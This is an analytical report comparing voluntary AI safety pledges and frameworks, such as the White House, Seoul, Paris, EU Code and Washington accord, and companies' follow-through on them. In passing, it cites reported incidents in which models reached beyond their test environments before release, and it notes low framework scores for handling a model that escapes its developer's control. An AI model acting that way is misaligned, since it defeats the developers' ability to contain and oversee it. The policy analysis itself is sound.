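The Dumfries text is very shallow and nearly everyone could accept it, which fits the theory, but its royal host explains the shallowness at least as well. A British monarch stays out of political disputes, so a royal initiative could hardly have proposed fines, compulsory audits or a limit on what companies may build.

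### A code with a law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between a pledge and a law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and respect copyright. For the most powerful models, companies must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so independent experts wrote the Code to fill it in, and the European Commission published the Code in July 2025. A company can sign the Code or show its compliance with the Act another way. In either case, the Act's duties apply, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

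The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions.

Both companies gave reasons for refusing, which Microsoft and Amazon seem not to have done in Washington. xAI accepted the most demanding chapter on severe risks but rejected the part that threatened the supply of training data. Meta complained mainly about legal exposure. Safety testing does not seem to have been the main obstacle for either company, so a pledge can lose signatories over demands that have little to do with safety.

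The safety chapter is the most demanding of the texts compared here. A signatory must give the regulator a safety framework and a report on each model it covers, and it must usually let independent outsiders evaluate the model. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can ask for more evidence.

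The list of 26 companies is weak evidence that a strict text can attract many signatories. The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, and most of the 26 were small firms that built none. These firms promised documentation and respect for copyright. Only a handful of companies took on the strict duties, and they would have faced similar duties under the Act without signing.

The Code works a little like the separate limits in Gilligan's model, because a small firm can join without weakening Google's commitments. It also removes the main advantage of refusing to sign. Barrett worried that countries would avoid a demanding treaty by staying outside it, but Meta refused to sign the Code and still had to obey the Act.

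### New Delhi and China

The company commitments from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which followed the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, are harder to compare on depth. They dealt mainly with sharing anonymous findings about how people use AI and with testing models in more languages. Both may be useful, but neither is aimed at severe risks, so a low safety score would be weak evidence that the sponsors had accepted shallower commitments to get more signatures.

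The governments' own New Delhi declaration fits the theory better. MeriTalk contrasts it with the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. More than 80 governments and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi text, which emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The longer list went with a softer text, but the American position had also changed by then, and the declaration's framing matched what the Trump administration wanted.

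In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments under a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models for dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises broadly resemble the White House commitments of 2023. Chinese rules already required security assessments of many public chatbots, so some of the promises probably restated the law. Scoring this pledge would require checking the exact wording of the Chinese text, because English summaries tend to omit qualifiers such as "as appropriate".

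### Scoring six texts

The table scores the other pledges from 0 to 2 on each of the five features of stated depth. A pledge gets 2 points for specific duties if an outsider could check most of them, and for coverage if the duties clearly apply to models before release. It gets 2 for outside checks if the company does not choose the checker, for deadlines if the main duties have dates, and for consequences if a breach can bring a penalty. A pledge that partly meets a standard gets 1 point. The third column shows how many of five large American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed.

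| Pledge | Companies at launch | Large developers | Specific duties | Models covered | Outside check | Deadline | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington accord, 2026 | 6 | All five | 2: internal team, auditor, board committee | 2: "during training and deployment" | 1: "independent external auditor", chosen by the company | 0 (1 since December) | 0: "morally binding" | 5 (6 since December) |
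| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 | Four, without xAI | 1: firm on access to model weights, vague elsewhere | 1: "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | 1: outside experts help with testing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 or 10 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 1: disclosure and shutdown firm, most others soft | 2: "including during training and internal use" | 1: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | 0 | 0 | 4 |
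| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 | All five | 1: a promise to stop, at a threshold the company sets | 1: before and during training only "as appropriate" | 0: "if at all" | 1: safety framework due by the next summit | 0 | 3 |
| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | 26, plus xAI for this chapter | Four, without Meta | 2: framework, model reports, incident reports | 2: throughout development, for the most powerful models | 2: the regulator | 2: incident reports within days | 2: fines under the AI Act | 10 |
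| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No list | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed | 0: "safe, honest and transparent by design" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another reader could reasonably change several of these scores by a point. The totals are even cruder, because they count a missing deadline the same as a missing penalty.

### Whether short lists go with stricter texts

Four of the texts are voluntary pledges with a known number of signatories. The pledges signed by 6, 7, about 10 and 16 companies have totals of 5, 3, 4 and 3, respectively. The pledge with the fewest signatories is the strictest, and the one with the most is tied for the lowest total. The rank correlation between the number of signatories and the total is about −0.63, in the direction that the theory predicts. This measure runs from −1, when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they match.

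That correlation is weak evidence. Randomly reassigning the four totals among the four lists would produce a correlation at least this negative a quarter of the time, and would produce a perfect reverse order one time in 24. Although there are good reasons to leave out the EU Code, adding it would reverse the correlation to about +0.21, because the Code has the longest list and by far the strictest text.

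Even the weak pattern disappears if one counts only the leading developers among the signatories. All five signed the Washington and Seoul pledges, which score 5 and 3. Only two signed the Paris Call, which scores 4.

The scores also leave out Seoul's promise to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough. Nobody promised this in Washington or Paris. None of the five features measures how much a promise would cost to keep, and not releasing a finished model might cost a company more than any audit. Giving Seoul one extra point for this promise would weaken the correlation from −0.63 to −0.32. On this promise alone, the longest voluntary list has the strongest text, contrary to the simple prediction.

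### Other explanations

The Seoul result probably came mostly from letting each company set the threshold at which its promise to stop would apply. The sponsors seem to have found a version of Gilligan's separate limits, but this gave the stricter companies no way to hold the laxer ones to a higher standard. The Paris Call has no shared limits either, and its signatories did not promise to set their own.

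All six Washington signatories had also signed the Seoul commitments, five of them in 2024 and Nvidia in 2025, so the Washington accord's score understates what they have promised altogether. A company that has published thresholds under one pledge and hired an auditor under another could ask the auditor to check whether its models stay within the thresholds. That would be much stricter than either text alone, though the Washington accord does not require it. A new pledge may be short and undemanding partly because its sponsors are counting on older ones.

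The date of a pledge also matters. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause on hacking with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. These incidents happened before release, so it is not surprising that the 2026 Washington and Paris texts cover more of training than the older ones. Officials drafting the 2023 commitments had much less reason to consider training. The coverage column therefore at least partly reflects what people feared in each year, and it accounts for one of the two points that separate Washington from Seoul.

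Comparing only pledges from autumn 2026 removes most of this difference. The Washington accord had 6 signatories and scores 5, and the Paris Call had 9 or 10 and scores 4. This again fits the theory, but any two pledges that differ in both number of signatories and score must either fit the theory or contradict it, so a single pair is very weak evidence. Dumfries cannot be included because it has no list of signatories.

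The convening government might matter more than the number of signatories. The 2023 commitments score two points lower than the accord, even though the Biden administration presented them as a step towards regulation, while President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and promised on the day of the accord that he would never "stifle" the technology. If a believable threat of law makes pledges deeper, the 2023 text should be the stricter one. Companies may have expected regulation in September 2026 despite the president's position, because state legislatures were passing laws of their own and a congressional election was five weeks away. The accord also leaves room to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

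Although one company wrote it for its competitors, Zuckerberg's draft became the highest-scoring voluntary pledge in the table. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already doing some of what it required or had promised to. A promise to have an internal safety team is easy to check, and it is easy to keep if the team already exists. The accord may score high for specific duties because its author knew which ones the companies could easily meet. If so, its stated depth reflects the existing practices of six rich companies more than how far the accord will change them. A smaller company with no safety team would find the same text much more demanding, and no such company has signed it.

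Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His objection applies to all of the voluntary texts, however many companies signed them, since none has a penalty. This is the only column in which they do not differ. Only the EU Code has a penalty, and it comes from the Act. If Downs and colleagues are right that deep promises need punishment behind them, the voluntary pledges may all be too shallow for the number of signatories to make a visible difference.

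Four voluntary pledges are too few to separate the possible explanations for their differences. They differ in date, host and origin of the draft as well as in number of signatories. A formula with a constant and almost any three factors can fit four totals exactly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the right factors had been chosen. A fifth or sixth pledge would help only if it combined these features differently, for example if a government reused an old text with a new list of signatories.

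Early drafts and companies' reasons for not signing could be more informative than additional lists of signatories. If Microsoft or Amazon explained why it did not sign in Washington, or Google and Meta why they stayed out of the Paris Call, readers could see whether the demands had put them off. If Zuckerberg published his first draft, readers could compare it with the page that the six signed. The only such evidence so far is the reasons Meta and xAI gave for rejecting parts of the EU Code, which concern copyright and legal risk more than safety.

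## Whether early signatories kept their promises better than late ones

A strict pledge does little if its signatories ignore it. If pledges weaken because weaker performers join, late signatories should have kept fewer of their promises than early ones. We can test this with the White House and Seoul pledges, because both gained signatories after their launch and researchers have since checked each signatory.

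### Thirty indicators, sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. The promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example, became two indicators: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers its AI systems. A company got 1 point if its own published documents showed that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers counted evidence up to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model on that date.

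Two researchers independently judged each of the 16 companies on each of 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge itself, because it is unclear exactly what "protecting children" requires of an AI company. The team gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also acted against the same goal. Meta, for example, received credit for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

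OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The reported average is 52% on the journal's web page, 53% in the abstract of the longer preprint, and 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper. The results section of the published paper gives 53.3%, which is the most reliable figure because it matches the score table, where the companies earn 256 of the 480 points.

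Of the eight promises, the companies did worst at protecting model weights, whichever of the preprint's two averages is used. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. The sixteen companies earn 11 of 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three points and 8 of 48 (16.7%) without them.

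### The three joining groups

Adding up the points by joining date gives the following averages.

| Joined | Points out of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon 20, Meta 20, Inflection 11 | 145 / (7 × 30) = 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 16, Nvidia 15, Salesforce 15, Palantir 14, Cohere 13, Scale AI 12, Adobe 11, Stability AI 11 | 107 / (8 × 30) = 44.6% |
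| July 2024 | Apple 4 | 4 / (1 × 30) = 13.3% |

On the 2024 scores, the pledge's average is 69.0% for the July 2023 companies alone, 56.0% with the September companies added, and 53.3% with Apple added too. Six of the seven July companies scored higher than every September company, and the seventh, Inflection, tied with Adobe and Stability AI just above Apple. The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 11 points each instead of 14 and 12, but this inconsistency hardly affects the comparison, since using the lower scores would reduce the September average to 42.9%.

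The gap varies a great deal from promise to promise.

| Promise | July 2023 companies | September 2023 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 10 of 14 points (71%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Share information about risks | 21 of 28 (75%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Test models by attacking them | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Research harms to society | 20 of 28 (71%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
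| Protect model weights | 8 of 21 (38%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Publish reports on models | 37 of 49 (76%) | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Develop AI for society's greatest challenges | 9 of 21 (43%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Label AI-made pictures and sound | 28 of 28 (100%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |

The July and September companies scored closest on promises that require little of them or help to sell products. On testing models, protecting their weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which bear most directly on severe risks, the July companies earned 30 of 56 points (54%) and the September companies 9 of 64 (14%). This gap is less visible in the overall average because an education programme earns the same point as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

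### Time, size, the Forum and duties that do not fit

The July signatories had only about seven and a half weeks longer to act than the September signatories. If every company had started from zero on the day it signed and gained points at a steady rate, the July companies would have gained 69 percentage points in a little over 17 months, or about 4 a month. The extra weeks would then account for about 7 points, leaving more than 17 points of the gap. Even 7 is probably too many, because the companies did not start from zero. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice older than the signature could earn a point.

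Apple's case is different because it signed about five months before the cut-off. At the same steady rate, it would have reached about 20%. It scored 13%, which is low, but the shorter time could explain most of the gap between Apple and the July companies. One company with so little time since signing is almost no evidence about late joiners in general.

Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Ten of the sixteen companies were listed on a stock exchange at the end of 2024, counting Google through its parent company, and the other six were private. The listed companies earned 160 of 300 points and the private ones 96 of 180, which is 53.3% for both groups. A stock market listing is a crude measure of size, and OpenAI was not a small firm by then. But Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, and Anthropic scored higher than IBM with a tiny fraction of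 IBM's workforce.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates high scorers from low scorers more clearly than when a company signed. The six members hold the top six places and average 74.4%, while the ten other companies average 40.7%. Most members earned a point for being in the Forum, because it counted as a body that shares information on risks. Without that indicator, the averages change only slightly, to 73.6% and 41.7%.

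All six Forum members signed the White House pledge in July 2023, and none of the companies that signed in September belonged to the Forum. Only Inflection can help separate the effect of signing early from that of Forum membership, because it signed in July but never joined. Its 37% is below the September average, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. But Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and a company in that position has priorities other than writing safety reports.

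The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises by publishing technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. But its entry rules select companies that already do much of this work, and Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. A simpler explanation is that the White House first approached the leading developers, which already had the largest safety teams and also founded or joined the Forum. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices were closer to the pledge's terms.

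The remaining complaint is that some promises do not suit some companies. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software built around models, and a promise to guard unreleased weights means little to a company that has few. But poorly suited promises both helped and hurt the late signatories' scores. Companies that do not generate images or audio with AI got full marks for labelling them, which is why that promise averages 92%.

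Dropping the seven indicators on weights and labelling removes both effects. The July companies then have 109 of 161 points (67.7%) and the September companies 73 of 184 (39.7%). The gap grows from about 24 percentage points to 28, so the duties that fit the companies worst cannot be its main cause. The September companies did worst on rewarding people who find faults in an AI product, a duty that suits a software seller well.

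Another problem is that the researchers scored every company's flagship model, but on one reading of the July text, five of the eight promises applied only to companies that had led the industry. Some of Inflection's zeros may therefore be for promises it did not yet have to keep, and the same may be true of some September companies.

### Why silence counts as zero

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence. They used only documents that the companies had released, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. This is fair in one way, but only the sixth promise, on public reports, requires companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero for it because it had published nothing on the subject. Some of the missing information also belongs to governments or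 other firms, so a company may not be free to publish it.

Wang and colleagues reply that companies could disclose more without harm. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so companies evidently can disclose something about their weights.

Most scores are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of follow-through. This affects the comparison between the groups because the late signatories seem to disclose less about what they do. The paper names eight companies that have published material on how they carried out the White House commitments, including all seven of the July companies but only Salesforce from the nine others. Publishing such material makes it much easier for a researcher to find points to award a company, whatever it does in practice.

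The July companies lead by 15 percentage points on public reporting, the one promise a company breaks by staying silent. On the 23 other indicators, where a silent company might still be doing good work, they lead by 27 points (67.1% against 39.7%). We would expect this if silence explained part of their overall lead, although public reporting also includes some easy points. For instance, every company reported what its models can do, since doing so also advertises them.

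The indicator on safety evaluations is stronger evidence of a difference in conduct. Five of the seven July companies had published safety evaluation results for their flagship models, and none of the eight September companies had. Some September companies may have thought the promise did not cover their models. Even so, the difference is likely real, though probably smaller than 24 points.

### Which Seoul signatories published a safety framework

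The central promise at Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. The sixteen original signatories had from May 2024 until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish one. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

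Few other companies published frameworks quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. That implies that about five companies had one at the start of 2025, including the three whose frameworks predate the pledge, so at most two or three had published a new one in the seven months after the Seoul pledge.

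A week after the Paris summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had missed the deadline for at least one part of the promise. This is a stricter test than whether a company published a framework. Meta did publish one, and xAI released a draft that February and a final version in August, six months late. Four of the original signatories had published no framework by the end of the year.

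The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lets readers compare the original sixteen signatories with the four companies that joined just before the summit.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |
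| Share with a framework | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

IBM summarised its existing AI rules but did not publish a dedicated framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as frameworks would raise the early signatories' share to 75%. There were only four late signatories, so a framework from MiniMax would have raised their share to 75% too.

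The number of signatories with a published framework was still 12 of 20 in 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The companies may have done more in private. Mistral, for example, may have written a framework that outsiders can't see, because it signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most powerful models to give a framework to the regulator but not to the public.

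A company's home country predicts whether it has published a framework better than the date it signed. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published one, but only three of the nine others have. Among the Americans, both late signatories have published, compared with seven of the nine early ones. The other two late signatories are Chinese and have not published, but neither has Zhipu, a Chinese company that signed at the start. Chinese companies already face compulsory security assessments at home, and American ones may care more about readers in Washington and California. The apparent difference between early and late signatories therefore arises because two of the four late ones are Chinese.

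Publishing a framework has also become weaker evidence of what the pledge achieves. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that publishes one now may be doing so because of the law.

### What the twelve frameworks promise

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a document that commits it to little. To measure how much each framework commits its company to do, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Each criterion has a weight and is scored from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary), with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such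 as "may consider".

| Dimension | What it covers | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and new dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting the level of risk the company will accept, and thresholds to match | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
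| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that they work | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who audits | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last column shows what a company would score by copying the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Overall, that would be 54%, three times the median. Low scores are partly due to the demanding standard, which other industries took decades to reach, but much of the shortfall is in things that some competitor has already agreed to do.

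The main gaps are in the steps that the rest depend on. No company scores above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. None reaches 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it will accept. The median score for dealing with a model that escapes its developer's control is 6%. Most companies have no senior officer responsible for risk, seven of the twelve do not mention internal audit, and none promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

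Stelling and colleagues scored companies on their documents, so they may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Earlier frameworks score higher on the whole. The three companies that had a policy before Seoul scored 34%, 33% and 20%, an average of 29%. The seven other original signatories average about 16%: G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI (16%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The late signatories, Nvidia (16%) and Magic (11%), average 13.5%.

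Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of that early lead. Google DeepMind also had a policy before Seoul, yet it scored lower than G42 and Meta, which had to write theirs from scratch. The researchers scored the 2025 versions of the policies, after Anthropic and OpenAI had time to revise theirs, so the lead could be due to practice as much as to greater commitment.

The gap in scores between the seven companies that wrote a framework after signing at Seoul and the two that joined later is under 3 points. Nvidia scored higher than any other company on making risk awareness part of daily work and on rehearsing for emergencies. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies not at the frontier might find ambitious promises easier to write because they are less likely to have to act on them. If so, a good score would mean less for a late signatory than for an early one.

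METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that a framework may contain, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting development. The ten original signatories with a framework have 7.7 elements on average, while the later signatories Magic and Nvidia have seven and five. But Cohere, an original signatory, has only four. Seoul's most demanding promise concerns halting development and deployment, and six of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting both. All six belong to original signatories, but the other four original signatories with a framework lack conditions for one or both.

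### Newer scorecards

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad scorecard. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades follow the American scale, from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall score and grade | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
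|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
| Meta | May 2024 | 1.32 (D+) | D | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) | May 2024 | 0.88 (D−) | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 (D−) | D− | D− |
| xAI | May 2024 | 0.65 (F) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 (F) | D | F |
| Mistral | May 2024 | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | F |

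The index can't compare early signatories with late ones, because all seven signatories it covers signed in May 2024. It does show wide differences among the original sixteen, which may have grown since they signed or existed from the start. The early group includes both the best and the worst performer on the index, and Mistral scored below two Chinese companies that never signed. The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two other companies 0.67, but part of this gap is circular, because taking part in the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators.

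The institute supplemented public documents with a survey, and the five companies that answered it received the five highest scores. The reviewers may have marked the others down partly for lack of information, or careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. Mistral told Axios that the scoring method penalises companies that release their models openly (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Axios also reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concern about that risk.

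### A composition effect, backsliding or both

The White House scores look very much like a composition effect, because weaker performers joined after stronger ones and lowered the average by 16 points. The invented example of seven careful companies and eight less careful ones happens to show the same drop.

Nobody scored the July companies before September 2023, so their later score of 69% could be an improvement or a decline. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the July companies about their progress a year after they signed, and six replied. Wang and colleagues found much the same strengths and weaknesses as she did, which is mildly reassuring, but she gave no scores that could show a change.

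The evidence that early signatories kept their promises better is much weaker for Seoul. The late signatories were a little less likely to publish a framework, and the two that did scored slightly lower. But the difference in publication would have disappeared if one company had decided differently, and the companies' nationality explains it better than when they joined.

Neither the White House scores nor METR's count can show backsliding, because each measures the companies at only one point in time. A count of published frameworks would rarely fall anyway, because a company that weakens its framework still has one.

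Two of the other sources do measure the same companies more than once. Stelling and colleagues scored xAI and Google DeepMind again after both revised their frameworks in 2025, and several of their scores fell, mostly because firm promises had become optional or vague. Both companies had signed at Seoul in 2024, so these early signatories weakened their promises, though their conduct may not have worsened. Such scores also go out of date quickly. The study's figure for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of the company's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

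Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the previous edition of the institute's index in December 2025, which covered eight companies. Among the six Seoul signatories in both editions, three grades fell, one rose and two stayed the same. Of the two companies that never signed, one had a lower grade and the other had the same grade. Grades fell for half of each group, which gives no sign that belonging to a growing pledge made companies worse. Eight companies are far too few to rule out such an effect, and the institute added two indicators between the editions, on military use and on serious incidents, which could have lowered a grade without any change in how a company tests its models.

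The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies in the index, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. All four were among the first to sign both the White House and Seoul pledges, so the arrival of later signatories can't explain the weakening.

Someone could test the White House pledge properly by scoring the same sixteen companies on the same 30 indicators again, and Wang and colleagues have published their search scripts and sources for anyone to use. But companies often take old documents off their websites, and because silence scores zero, a company that did this would seem to have broken a promise. Researchers would have to separate practices that companies had ended from pages they had merely deleted, and they would probably need answers from the companies to do so.

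## How individual companies weakened or strengthened their promises after signing

An annual score may show that a company has weakened its safety commitments, but it seldom shows why. Company documents are more useful for that, since most are dated and many give reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the earliest signatories, so their later decisions are a good place to check whether companies weakened their commitments because others had joined.

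### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose danger it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule in a report on its voluntary commitments dated 7 February 2025, the day four more companies joined the Seoul list.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule. A model with "High" capability, one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards meet this standard, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The new rule is not clearly weaker, because the score used under the old rule also depended on OpenAI's judgement.

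A clause about competitors is harder to defend as a clarification. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under the full *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's stated reason was that a careless release elsewhere would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk.

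Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk against their competitors, which could weaken standards collectively. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50. Attackers whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that stopping only 60 of every 100 would barely raise the overall risk. It would still be more protective than the rival and would only have to announce the change. Other companies with a similar rule could do the same, and all of them would drift towards the least careful developer.

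The conditions also cover only some of the ways rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group makes an ordinary decision about safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when a rival's conduct influences one of these decisions.

OpenAI's clause appeared 67 days after the Seoul list grew, which fits the theory that newcomers weaken early signatories' promises. But the clause is triggered by a dangerous release from any developer, whether or not that developer has signed anything. If careless developers joined a pledge and improved their safeguards, the clause could become less likely to apply, and more signatories would then help protect the depth of OpenAI's promise.

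OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers, arguing that persuasion needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. OpenAI mentioned neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge in its announcement.

### Anthropic stops promising to stop alone

Anthropic weakened a basic promise in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. The new version no longer makes that promise unconditionally. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

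Anthropic gave several reasons. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead, that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

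Rivals and a change of government explain this better than new signatories do. The Seoul list had grown a year earlier, by only four companies, none of them ahead of Anthropic. The bigger problem seems to be that each Seoul company had set its own thresholds, so Anthropic could not count on the others to stop when it did. A binding common threshold would have answered much of Kaplan's argument, though it might have kept some companies from signing.

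Anthropic now promises less about what it will do if it finds serious risks in its models. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on those risks, which METR has since reviewed several times. Readers can therefore check more of what Anthropic believes about its models.

### A report that came three weeks late

Google's case is about its conduct rather than the wording of its promise. In 2023 it promised to publish reports on significant new models it released to the public. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and described it as one of the most capable models in the world, but did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail.

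Google said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model was more generally available. Anyone could already use the model, so calling it experimental did little to protect the public. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

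The Seoul signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out their promises, but they set no deadline for publishing a report on each model. Publishing 22 days late may therefore go against the pledge's purpose without clearly breaking any of its terms. The delay also doesn't show that Google skipped any tests. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the delay happened because more companies had signed the pledge, and a rush to release a strong model is enough to explain it.

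### How a California law made frameworks enforceable

Until 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived customers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, changed this in January 2026 for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. These companies still write most of their own rules, but they must now publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

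This gives companies a reason to write fewer checkable rules. A developer that promises ten named tests before every release and makes twelve releases a year gives officials 120 tests to check. If staff miss 5% of them, or six tests, the company could owe up to $6 million. Officials would have almost nothing to check if the developer had promised only "appropriate testing". The sums are small for companies of this size, but an official finding of a broken safety promise could cost much more in lawsuits and lost contracts. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

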